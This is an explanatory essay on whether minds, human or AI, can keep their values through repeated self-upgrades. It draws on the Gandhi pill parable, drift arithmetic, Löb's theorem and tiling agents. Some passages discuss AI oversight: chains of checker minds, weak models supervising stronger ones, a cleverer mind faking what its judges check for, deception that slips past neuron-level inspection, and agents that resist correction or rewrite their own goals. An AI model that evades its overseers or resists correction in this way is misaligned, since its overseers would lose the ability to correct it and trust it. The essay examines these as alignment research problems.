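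Suppose Gandhi decides, after careful thought, to stop at five pills. Once he has taken them, he is slightly less of a pacifist than when he set the limit, and being 90 per cent as reluctant to kill as the original Gandhi no longer sounds so bad to him. If every version of him will accept becoming five points more murderous, he will eventually be killing people.

Alexander thought it would be odd to refuse even the first pill, since it is close to free money. He proposed that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and make it hard for his later selves to cross. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. The limit of five is somewhat arbitrary, but the original Gandhi chose it, and the friend has taken no pills. One reader suggested that Gandhi should treat the first pill as a decision to take the whole series.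 That seems right if he has no such friend.

The woman in the clinic could also set a limit, perhaps by telling the engineers to stop after the third change. But Gandhi can measure his drift by counting pills because he knows what each one does, while she can't tell from the number of treatments how much her values have changed, if at all. Gandhi is also selling his values, whereas she would lose hers by accident, so she needs to know how accidental changes add up.

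### How small errors add up

Suppose each upgrade shifts her values by a small amount, *s*, in an unintended direction. Nobody has a unit for measuring this, but we can think of *s* as a shift too slight for her family to notice. If the directions are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel, and after *n* steps she will typically be about *s* × √*n* from where she started. After a hundred steps, that is 10*s*, compared with 100*s* if every shift is in the same direction.

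Something might also pull her back. Suppose each step removes a tenth of whatever deviation has built up, then adds a new error in an unrelated direction. Each step then changes her typical squared distance from the start from *D* to 0.81*D* + *s*². This levels off at *D* = *s*²/0.19, a typical distance of about 2.3*s*, however many steps she takes.

One deviation could also lead to another, since a woman who cares a little less about honesty may be a little less careful about the next change. The table compares these possibilities.

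| How the errors combine | Distance after 10 steps | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated directions | 3.2*s* | 10*s* |
| Same direction every time | 10*s* | 100*s* |
| Unrelated directions, with a tenth of the deviation removed at each step | 2.2*s* | 2.3*s* |
| Same direction, with a tenth removed at each step | 6.5*s* | 10*s* |
| Unrelated directions, with the deviation growing by 2 per cent at each step | 3.5*s* | 36*s* |

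When the errors are unrelated, whether something pulls her back or makes the drift worse matters little over ten steps but a great deal over a hundred. So a clinic with a good record over ten changes couldn't assume that the next ninety would go as well.

The model also helps explain when small steps are safer than large ones. Suppose a single large operation would shift her values by 100*s*, and engineers divide it into a hundred small ones that each shift them by *s*. If the errors are unrelated, the total is only 10*s*. If they all go in the same direction, the total is still 100*s*. And if every operation adds a fixed error, no matter how small the change it makes, a hundred operations will do more damage than one.

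There is some reason to expect errors in the same direction. Dopamine agonists pushed many patients towards gambling and overspending, and a series of upgrades that all worked on dopamine might keep pushing that way. The clinic's way of choosing upgrades could have a similar effect. Suppose that it tries 20 versions of each change and keeps the one that most improves problem-solving. On average, the best of 20 is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the gain in problem-solving has a correlation of just 0.1 with coldness towards other people, the winning version will also be about 0.19 standard deviations colder than average. Taking *s* as one standard deviation, a hundred rounds would make her about 19*s* colder, though nobody had tried to make her cold. (Competition among uploads could favour coldness in much the same way without any clinic.)

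### Whether a changed mind would turn back

In these terms, Nesov argued in 2010 that nothing removes the deviation, because each changed mind judges by its changed values. His claim that preference contains a great deal of detail makes the problem worse. Someone who wanders at random along a straight road will keep passing her starting point. But values can vary in thousands of ways, so nearly every new shift will be unrelated to the earlier ones, and the mind will almost never return to its original values by luck.

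But she may still have reasons to turn back. If the fourth change made her less honest but left her love for her children intact, she might notice that they had stopped trusting her and ask the clinic for help. As long as most of her values are intact, they can give her reasons to repair the others. If many of them weaken together, she may have no strong motive left to repair any of them.

The parts of a person that upgrades leave unchanged might also help keep her values stable. Children are born with genes very like their parents', so even when one generation adopts strange opinions, the next starts life with roughly the usual human instincts. An adult who keeps the same body, friends and job has some of this stability too. Upgrades that directly changed her emotions would weaken it, as would genetic engineering that changed what children are born wanting.

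Nobody has measured how strong either of these influences is, but the clinic can deliberately create a stronger one by keeping a record of what she was like and giving somebody the power to act on it.

### Backups and trial copies

Engineers can save an upload before every change and restore her if something goes wrong. They could also use the backups to find out which change did the damage. Suppose she seems cold after a hundred changes. They could run the backup from the fiftieth, then the twenty-fifth if she already seems cold or the seventy-fifth if she doesn't. About seven comparisons would identify the change responsible. If the coldness came on gradually, however, no single change caused it, and they would have to decide how much coldness was acceptable.

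A backup is useful only if somebody notices the damage and restores the earlier version. The changed woman may be content as she is, so the decision can't be left to her. Engineers can avoid this problem by trying each change on a copy first. A commenter in a 2026 discussion under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) proposed running every major change in isolation for a while and then undoing it. The unchanged person would read a record of the trial version's thoughts and decide whether to make the change again. The commenter wasn't sure whether this was better than keeping a copy close to one's original self to approve each major shift in beliefs.

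Keeping the original seems much better for preventing slow drift. Suppose a judge can't notice any shift smaller than a certain size. If each version of the woman judges only the next one, every change can fall just below that limit, and a hundred changes can take her nearly a hundred times that far. If her original self compares every new version with herself, she will notice as soon as the total passes the limit. The original Gandhi would likewise have objected to the sixth pill. But the original has to understand the mind she is judging, which gets harder as that mind becomes cleverer.

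Copies also provide the comparison group that a single patient lacks. Engineers could run one copy with the change and another without it through the same ten simulated years, then compare them. They could run fifty of each to help tell whether a small difference was due to chance. But all these copies would be people, and a clinic would need a very good justification for deleting them after every trial.

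None of this is available to a biological patient. Her doctors can try a treatment on volunteers or animals, but those brains differ from hers. Some treatments, like the Dutch patient's electrodes, are reversible, but most changes to genes or tissue are not.

### Waiting, and asking other people

Another commenter in the 2026 discussion pointed out that how long to wait between changes depends on the danger. A bad mistake usually shows up after one or two changes, so engineers should check often and stop early. Small errors may take thousands of changes to add up, and no short trial would reveal them. To find them, engineers would have to put a copy through a long series of changes and then show the result to someone from before the series began.

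A fast upload can wait years of subjective time after each change while little calendar time passes. If she runs at 1,000 times human speed and waits 10 subjective years after each of 100 changes, she can finish in one calendar year. At five times human speed, which may be more realistic on present chips, she would need 200 years. A biological woman who waited 10 years after each of 10 changes would need a century, so she would have to accept shorter waits, which can miss slow effects. In the French study of Parkinson's patients, impulse-control disorders kept appearing over five years, and a clinic that checked its patients only after six months would have missed many cases.

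The clinic can also ask people with unaltered minds. The woman's sister might notice that the woman no longer asks about anybody else's week, and the sister would judge this by the same standards as before the first treatment. A panel of such people would stay closer to the woman's original standards than she does herself, although its members would also change over the years. Uploads could avoid that change by restarting the panel from old scans each time it met. For a biological patient, a panel is probably the best substitute for an earlier copy of herself.

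### Chains of minds that check each other

If a panel can no longer understand the woman after her fiftieth change, it might ask somebody who can, such as the woman after her forty-ninth. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposed something similar for AI. Humans would check a mind a little cleverer than themselves, that mind would check a slightly cleverer one, and so on up to a mind far beyond human understanding. Armstrong thought people were hopeless at predicting what a set of moral rules would lead to but good at judging a result described to them. The most advanced mind would therefore predict the results, and people would judge whether they were acceptable. In a summary for an Oxford seminar, Armstrong claimed that this reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

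*AGI Chaining*, a wiki article by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists his rules for when things go wrong. If any mind in the chain says that it or another can't be trusted, people should collect what information they can and start the chain over. They should also start over if a mind passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain can stop people from shutting it down, they can only negotiate. If it breaks without anybody noticing, "we're probably doomed." The method would also be slow, because each mind has to be simple enough for the one below it to understand.

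A chain keeps each step up in intelligence small, but its upper members may still have drifted from the original values. In 2013 Armstrong illustrated this with an imaginary series of his own future selves, each of whom sincerely tries to be good and decides what the next should care about. The sixth makes himself value everything. The seventh is upset that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing happens. Armstrong didn't claim such drift was inevitable, but he wanted his initial values to have priority if the series strayed too far from them.

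The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to make the checkers stronger. A person works with many copies of an AI assistant, and together they make better decisions than the person or any one copy could alone. Christiano called this step amplification. Engineers then train a new, faster assistant to do what the whole team would have done. The same person teams up with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats. Uploads could check upgrades in a similar way. A hundred copies of the woman from before her fifth change could spend a year studying one copy from after it, with her original self in charge.

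OpenAI tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Researchers pretended not to know a direct method and gave the system only the small steps from which it could work one out. The experiment tested problem solving, so we can't learn from it whether values would survive the process.

Yudkowsky objected that a team of good people can produce something that isn't good. He imagined decent people each carrying out one small step of an enormous calculation that none of them understands, so that their decency has no effect on what the calculation does. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he thought that bad aims arise from particular pressures within a system, and he hoped to combine trustworthy assistants without creating them. In *Prize for probable problems*, he listed several ways the plan might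 fail, including that amplification might magnify certain errors, and that some important parts of thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person and impossible to break into smaller pieces.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center points out that inspecting an AI one neuron at a time could miss deception. Every neuron would pass, because no single neuron can be deceptive, even if together they made up a deceptive mind. This kind of inspection works only if harmless pieces can't combine into something harmful. The clinic has the same problem if it approves each change separately, because all the changes end up in one brain.

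### How good a test has to be

The figures for *s* are most useful for gradual drift. For sudden damage, it is easier to calculate the chance that the woman avoids it altogether. Suppose each change has a 5 per cent chance of seriously harming her values. Without tests, the chance that she gets through a hundred changes without serious harm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

Now suppose the clinic tests each change, catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and undoes them. Each change then has a 1 per cent chance of doing undetected harm, a fifth of the original 5 per cent. Her chance of getting through all hundred changes unharmed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the test catches 99 per cent of harmful changes, the risk at each change falls to 0.05 per cent and her chance rises to about 95 per cent.

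With the weaker test, she has a 90 per cent chance of keeping her values through the ten changes in the clinic's original offer. This is one reason why moderate biological enhancement might be safe enough. Its patients can't have backups or trial copies, as uploads can, but they also need to get through far fewer changes.

The clinic would struggle to confirm that a test catches 99 per cent of harms, because it would have to try the test on people whose values had certainly been damaged. If the test caught 300 cases out of 300, the clinic could be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. Engineers could create those cases deliberately in uploads, but that would mean damaging 300 people. A biological clinic would have to rely on people damaged by accidents and illnesses, and that damage may not resemble the harms that upgrades cause.

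The calculation also assumes that harms show up before the clinic makes its decision. If a fifth of them appear only years later, a test that catches 99 per cent of the rest catches only about 79 per cent of all harms, and her chance of getting through a hundred changes drops from 95 per cent to about 35 per cent. Backups would let the engineers go back after discovering such a harm, but she would lose every later upgrade and the years she had lived since.

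The calculation also doesn't allow for judges who change along with her. If her previous self does the testing, the test may get worse as they both drift. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of harms at the first change and one percentage point fewer at each later change, until it catches none at the hundredth. Her chance of coming through unharmed is then only about 8 per cent. This is a strong argument for having unaltered people take part at every stage.

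Adding judges can help a lot if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people each catch 80 per cent of harms, and any of them can veto a change. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a harm only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time, and the woman has about a 96 per cent chance of getting through a hundred changes unharmed. But if half the harms each judge misses are ones nobody could see, her chance is only about 60 per cent, and adding more judges would barely improve it. Since copies of one person share most of their blind spots, a panel should include people unlike her and each other, even though they know her less well than her copies do.

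### When the woman is far cleverer than her judges

After enough changes, the woman may understand the panel far better than its members understand her. They can still check whether she keeps her promises, visits her children and tells the truth about things they can verify. But she knows what they are checking and could fake whatever they hope to see. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* had a similar worry about letting a future self argue for removing a safeguard, because that self might be "much smarter than me but also evil."

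Adding more judges may not help. Christiano proposed asking three minds to discuss a decision and then vote, so that two sound ones could outvote a bad one. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, at least two of the three will be bad only about 3 times in 10,000. But he noted that this works only if the sound minds can recognise good proposals and all three have roughly equal abilities. A hostile superintelligence, for example, could probably persuade two honest humans to agree to almost anything.

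AI researchers study a version of this problem by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* uses the weak model to represent humans and the strong one to represent the much cleverer systems that people may one day have to oversee. Such experiments are informative because researchers can choose tasks with known answers and check how far the strong model has gone wrong. But nobody knows the correct answers about what the woman should value after her hundredth change.

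Her original self would know best what she wanted to keep, but might not be able to follow the later woman's thinking. Her most recent self could follow it but may have drifted too. The clinic could consult every version in between and ask each to explain the next one to those before it. If most of the versions were honest, they might expose one that wasn't. But each version inherits the changes made before it, so a mistake at the twentieth change could affect the judgement of the eighty versions that follow. To trust the last version, the original would need a reason that didn't depend on the later versions' word, such as a proof she could check.

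## What theory says about a mind designing a smarter successor

Such a proof would have to cover decisions that nobody can list in advance. If the woman could work out everything her upgraded self would do, she would already be as clever as that self. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), calls this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. She therefore has to judge her later self on more general grounds. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, whose paper *New report* introduces, call this Vingean reflection.

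People can sometimes do this. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten the champion themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible games. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that this gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. The woman would like similar reason to believe that her later self will try to look after her children.

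Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term "robust delegation" for the general problem of an agent that wants to create a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The agent has all the power beforehand, because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor has the power afterwards because it is much more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a separate successor and keeping one's own goals through an upgrade, because a future self is also a part of the world that the present self can influence only through what it does now.

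The successor also has a problem, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to that of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. Some of the goals may rest on mistaken beliefs about the world, and the toddler may seem to want almost anything, depending on how the adult asks. So even if the upgraded woman were completely loyal to her earlier self, she might not know how to act on that loyalty.

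The standard theory of rational choice is little help here because it assumes a perfect reasoner, who already knows everything that follows from what she knows. Such a reasoner could predict her successor exactly. Theorists have had to look for other models, and each leaves out something that matters to the woman.

### Why a mind would protect its goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a general reason to expect minds to guard their goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if a mind's future versions also work towards it, so a mind with almost any goal has a reason to keep it. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent judges its own future.

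In this model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also replace its own goal or its rules for making decisions. Its goal gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The paper's example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. Its designers want it to find good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its goal so that every situation scores 1. The table compares the paper's three kinds of agent using made-up figures, in which good play earns an average of 0.6 per step and an agent with no reason to prefer one move over another earns 0.1.

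| Agent | How it judges the rewrite | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it rewrites its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how it will then play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent has no reason to prefer either keeping its goal or changing it, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses to change its goal. Everitt and his colleagues proved in 2016 that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version it turns itself into will also choose perfectly, as judged by the original goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its goal if it modifies itself only when it expects a definite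 gain. The 2016 proof also covers agents that settle ties at random.

The woman ought to judge her likely behaviour after the upgrade by her present values, as the definition of value drift also requires. If the clinic asks her whether she will be content afterwards, it invites her to reason like the hedonistic agent. She reasons like the ignorant agent if she assumes that she will go on behaving as she does now.

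Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent that protects its goal will resist correction even if its designers gave it the wrong one. If it was supposed to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. If a person wanted to find out whether she was badly wrong about something, an agent that perfectly protected her present opinions would prevent her from doing so. To avoid this, her goal would have to include the wish to be corrected, stated precisely enough for the agent to act on.

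The model also leaves out her main difficulty, that the clinic can't tell her what each treatment will do to her values. An agent in the model knows exactly which new rules it is choosing, so it can work out what they will make it do. It also never becomes more intelligent, because it chooses perfectly from the start and no modification alters its beliefs.

### The Löbian obstacle

One way to recognise a safe change would be to demand a proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book by Hibbard, describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a machine that does this. One part of the machine acts in the world, while another searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it would better serve the machine's present goal. The machine switches only when it finds such a proof.

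The trouble starts when the successor also relies on proofs. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein imagines an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It writes its proofs in a formal theory, T, and is considering a successor with the same goal and theory. The AI can show that the successor will act only when T proves that an action is good. To approve the successor, it must also show that those actions will in fact be good. It doesn't know which actions they will be, so it needs a general rule inside T that whatever T proves is true.

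In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that no consistent theory of this strength can contain the rule for every sentence, even though the rule looks harmless when the designers chose T because they trusted it. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. In symbols, with □P meaning that T proves P, the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P.

The proof is short enough to follow. Let B be a sentence the AI should not believe, such as "making this woman indifferent to her children leads to a good outcome", and suppose that T contains the rule for B. Logicians have a standard way to construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then B is true". Then:

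1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has proved L. Those two results together give B. So if T proves L, it proves B as well.
2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves B".
3. The rule adds "if T proves B, then B is true". T can now prove "if T proves L, then B is true".
4. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
5. T can therefore prove that it has proved L, and B follows.

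The AI has now proved that the treatment is good without considering anything about the woman or her children. It could do the same for any other sentence, so if it trusted all of its own proofs in this way, it would approve of every action. Moving to a larger theory doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies there too. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) reaches the same limit for a series of growing theories.

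A theory can consistently include the rule that whatever a weaker theory proves is true. Start with ordinary arithmetic and call it T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same rule about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, and that successor can approve one that uses T₈. After ten upgrades, the AI uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. The designers could start at T₁₀₀₀ instead, but they would still have to limit the number of upgrades in advance, and each smarter mind would have to accept fewer proofs than the one that made it.

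An agent could also trust its later selves without asking for reasons, but it then runs into what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. Today it leaves the job to tomorrow's self, which it trusts to make sure the button gets pressed. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

Few people expect an AI to rely on formal proofs alone, and Fallenstein called the setting a toy model, but she defended it by pointing to the number of times an AI might rewrite itself. To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites, an AI can run a risk of only about one in 100 billion at each rewrite. Engineers can't confirm a risk that low by testing, because the AI would become vastly more capable than anything they can simulate. Formal proof was the only method she knew of that gives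 so much confidence. The woman goes through only ten changes, so for the same 99 per cent chance, the risk at each can be as high as one in a thousand.

### Partial ways round

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff announced their work on agents that could approve successors much like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern would repeat like tiles on a floor. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold. The woman would want more than that, because she might love her children less after an upgrade and still pass any threshold a court or a social worker would set.

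Another approach is to limit what the successor can do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its code. Both are sensible precautions, though nobody knows which parts of a brain would have to stay fixed.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period. This avoids the need for a complete self-proof, but it gives no assurance about harms that appear after the period ends.

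A more ambitious approach is to reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although self-reference still causes problems. One example is the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system knows its own probabilities exactly, giving the sentence 0.4 makes it true, so the system should give it 1, while giving it 0.6 makes it false, so the system should give it 0. In the same year, Paul Christiano and his colleagues avoided this contradiction by letting a system know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The system can then give the sentence a probability of one half while remaining unsure whether the exact value is slightly above or below that.

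*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) acknowledges that no real computer could run that system. It turns instead to logical induction, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016 for reasoners that haven't had time to work everything out. Logical induction treats beliefs about mathematics rather like prices in a market. The reasoner keeps adjusting the prices until no trader with limited computing power can easily profit from errors in them. This gives a better account of how a mind can hold beliefs about its own later beliefs. But the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and logical induction doesn't tell it how to act. An attempt to add a suitable decision rule did not produce a theorem about trusting successors.

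Demski and colleagues did prove such theorems for idealised agents that follow updateless decision theory. These agents ask what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would be in. One version chooses a plan for its whole life in a single calculation. If its reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it never gains by rewriting itself, because some plan without a rewrite produces the same behaviour. But this agent has already made all its decisions, so it never has to trust anyone.

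Another version decides as it goes along, so it does have to trust its later choices. The proof for this version needs strong assumptions. Each rewrite can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also be able to estimate how well its later choice will turn out without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and his colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that this assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. They add that no agent can fully learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

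In 2009, a commenter objected to Yudkowsky that no general method can check every program, and recent work has also returned to this objection. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the Harvard computer scientist Nada Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, which language models might now help to write. The system rejects any change without a proof, including many that would have been fine. This is a practical way to preserve properties that engineers can state exactly, which nobody has done for the woman's values.

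### Goals that nobody can write down

An agent that can't state its goal has to give its successor some measure of it, and pursuing that measure hard enough may defeat the goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result of this kind. The agent in it never modifies its goals, but its performance on its true objective falls because it adopts changes that pass a test, and the test is only a proxy for that objective.

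Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called quantilization, which means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 possible upgrades and is confident that it overrates them by no more than one point each on average. All the error could be in the upgrade that looks best, so the clinic could be wrong by 1,000 points if it chose that one. If it chooses at random from the best-looking tenth, its expected error is at most 1/0.1 = 10 points. The clinic gives up some improvement for this safety. But a mind that follows the rule has no particular reason to build it into its successor, so the caution may last for only one upgrade.

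A goal can also stop making sense, which Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent's goal refers to things in its picture of the world, and a better picture may not include them. Suppose a man's deepest wish is for his dead mother's soul to be at peace. After an upgrade he understands brains far better and concludes that there are no souls. He loves her as much as before, but he now has no way to fulfil his wish.

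He might decide that the wish was empty and drop it, or he might transfer it to the nearest thing that does exist, such as keeping her memory alive or carrying out her last requests. The old wish doesn't determine which of these is nearest, because he had never needed to distinguish them. De Blanc considered matching each state in the old picture of the world with whatever behaves most like it in the new one. This may work when the new picture is a more detailed version of the old, but it is less useful when nothing in the new picture behaves like a soul.

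The thing a mind values can split into several things as well as disappear. The woman wants her daughter to live. If the daughter becomes an upload with three copies and somebody deletes one, it is unclear whether the daughter has died. The woman's love developed in a world where that question never came up, so two upgraded versions of her could answer it differently and both claim to be faithful to her values.

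None of the ways around Löb's theorem deals with this, because a proof that a successor has the same goal covers only the goal as the earlier mind wrote it. Everitt and his colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining goals over what an agent does and perceives, which stay the same however its theories change. But the woman wants children to be happy, even when she isn't there to perceive it.

More recently, Benson-Tilsen has argued that the problem is deeper than any of these models suggests. He thinks that as a very capable mind keeps gaining understanding, even the parts its designers regarded as fundamental eventually change. He gives the example of a program that weighs hypotheses against evidence. It looks stable because its opinions change while its method of weighing them stays the same. But if the program became really capable, its actual thinking might happen outside the part its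 designers had labelled "hypotheses". A proof about that part would still hold, but the part would no longer control what the program did. He concludes that designers need to know what makes a feature of a mind last while strong forces are changing everything around it.

One reader found the steps of this argument too unclear to analyse. Another doubted that an extremely capable mind would bother to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen admitted that he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some sense. His argument is probably best taken as a warning that a proof only guarantees something about a description of a mind, and that the description may become out of date. The argument applies much less to a few modest changes that would leave a brain working in largely the same way.

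### What carries over to people

Löb's theorem applies to reasoners that act on proofs in a fixed formal theory, and people don't reason like that. A person can trust their own judgement in general and still expect to be wrong now and then, without contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can make statements about itself, and it offers two replacements meant to fit human-like belief. So the theorem doesn't prove that people can't upgrade themselves safely.

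Fallenstein considered this reply in an interview with MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser asked her about a man who feels sure that he could modify himself many times and keep his values, if he had enough time to think about each step. She thought the man was probably wrong. If he did succeed, she expected it would be because he had proved theorems and used a computer to check them.

People usually trust one another because of experience and similarity. A man lets his sister look after his children because he has seen her with them for years, and because she gets tired, feels pity and fears disgrace much as he does. He trusts himself to love them next year for the same reasons. The woman can rely on both kinds of evidence after her first treatment, but she can rely on them much less after her tenth.

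Muehlhauser gave his own life as an example of how little people change themselves. He went from fundamentalist Christian to scientific naturalist, which transformed how he handled evidence and argument. But as far as anyone knows, his brain kept learning from rewards by the same basic method. Fallenstein added that people may take up environmentalism or abandon it, but they don't become "committed triangularists" who think they have a moral duty to make every tool triangular. A change to the brain's architecture might produce values that strange to us.

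Losing a religion is also close to an ontological crisis, and many people come through it well. Those who believed they should be kind because God commands it usually go on being kind after they stop believing in God. People seem able to carry their values over to a new picture of the world, which is encouraging for the woman. Nobody can say exactly how they do this, but it presumably relies on feelings such as sympathy and shame, which people have toward others whatever theory they hold about them. An upgrade that didn't change those feelings might also preserve this ability.

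People protect their goals less strongly than the realistic agent does. Some knowingly take drugs that will make them care about little else, and many fail to foresee how a new job or a new circle of friends will change what they want. This weaker protection also lets them accept correction and acquire new values. But it means the woman can't count on herself to protect her values as an ideal agent would protect its goal.

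A person has no explicit goal, and uploading her would not give her one. But if engineers rewrote part of the simulation to run faster, they might be able to prove that the new code gives the same output as the old for every input. That would protect her values in full, whatever they are. They couldn't prove the same about an upgrade that improves her judgement, because it has to change some of the outputs.

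## How the difficulty compares with building an AI today

AI developers can't prove that their systems have good values either, but they have still built very capable ones, using a method that people discussing upgrades in 2009 and 2010 hardly considered. Whether this makes upgrading a person look easier or harder depends on what "no easier" means, and people have used the phrase in at least four ways.

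### Four ways to compare

The original argument was that anyone who knew enough to upgrade a mind deeply and keep its values would also know enough to build a good mind from scratch. That could be true even if upgrading were much more likely to work in practice. Two students may both need the same textbook to be sure of passing an exam, but if neither has it, the one who went to the lessons will probably do better. A person who already has human values is like the student who went to the lessons.

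The chance of success is hard to compare because people mean different things by success. The woman in the clinic wants to come through ten changes with her values intact. The people who proposed upgrading as a route to safety want good values in charge once superintelligent AI exists, so keeping her values is only their first stage. Suppose enhanced researchers have a 95 per cent chance of keeping ordinary values, and then a 30 per cent chance of working out how to build a good AI. The whole plan works 28.5 per cent of the time. It would be a mistake to compare the 95 per cent with an AI company's chance of getting a superintelligence right. But if the company's chance is only 10 per cent, the longer plan is still nearly three times as good. (All these figures are invented.)

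Time is a separate matter, since even an excellent plan is useless if AI arrives before the enhanced researchers grow up.

People also disagree about how bad failure would be. Yudkowsky expected in 2009 that a malfunctioning AI would mostly just kill everyone, while a failed upgrade might leave people under an insane ruler for ever. An AI with aims unrelated to people has no particular reason to keep them alive to suffer, but a mad upload might badly want subjects. If permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as extinction, a 1 per cent chance of it matters as much as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The contrast may be weaker now, because today's AIs learn from human writing and could fail in more human ways. Keeping each upload sane would not be enough either, because the groups of copies that Shulman described in 2010 could override human values without any member going mad.

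| | Uploads who redesign themselves | Moderately enhanced people | New-built AI, trained as it is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding required | Little to copy a person, a great deal to redesign one | Fairly little, if the method only combines gene variants found in living people | Little to make it capable; nobody knows how much to make its values dependable |
| Chance of good values | Good at first if the copy is accurate, then falling with each deep change | Probably good, though nobody has evidence about people as rare as one in a trillion | Unclear; some test results have improved, but models increasingly recognise tests |
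| Time needed | Decades, or perhaps a year or more after advanced AI | Decades, mostly for children to grow up | Very capable systems already exist |
| Cost of failure | Possibly permanent rule by a damaged mind or a group of copies | Limited, unless these people set the goals of an AI | Possibly human extinction |

Moderate enhancement compares well on everything except time.

### Minds that nobody designed

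To train an AI, developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. They have it predict an enormous amount of human writing and adjust the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it further by rewarding the behaviour they want. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can explain what most of them do.

In an early argument about brain emulation, one LessWrong commenter predicted that AI would come first, pointing out that few people kept scanning birds once they had working planes. That now looks like a good prediction, because people have built minds, or at least systems that do much of what minds do, without a deep understanding of how minds work.

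But the claim that upgrading is no easier was about building *good* minds, and developers still have no theory of preference. Anthropic instead has a constitution, a document in ordinary English about how its Claude models should behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a line from it asking for consistent behaviour whether or not a model thinks it is being tested. A person can read the constitution and see what Anthropic wants, but nobody can use it to calculate whether a particular change to the network would make the model less honest.

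If training turns out to give AIs dependable values, then developers never needed a theory of preference to build a good mind, and the two tasks don't depend on the same missing theory. But this wouldn't help the woman much. Training makes a huge number of small corrections throughout a network until its behaviour is acceptable, and doctors can't do that to a brain. Engineers might be able to do it to an upload, but they would be training her to have values they approved of, and she wants to keep her own. An AI developer has an easier job in that any of a wide range of decent characters is acceptable, although the woman already has the values she wants.

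If training can't give AIs dependable values, then nobody knows how to do that or how to upgrade a mind without losing its values. The comparison would then depend on which attempt is more likely to go wrong without a theory, and how badly, which the old argument doesn't settle.

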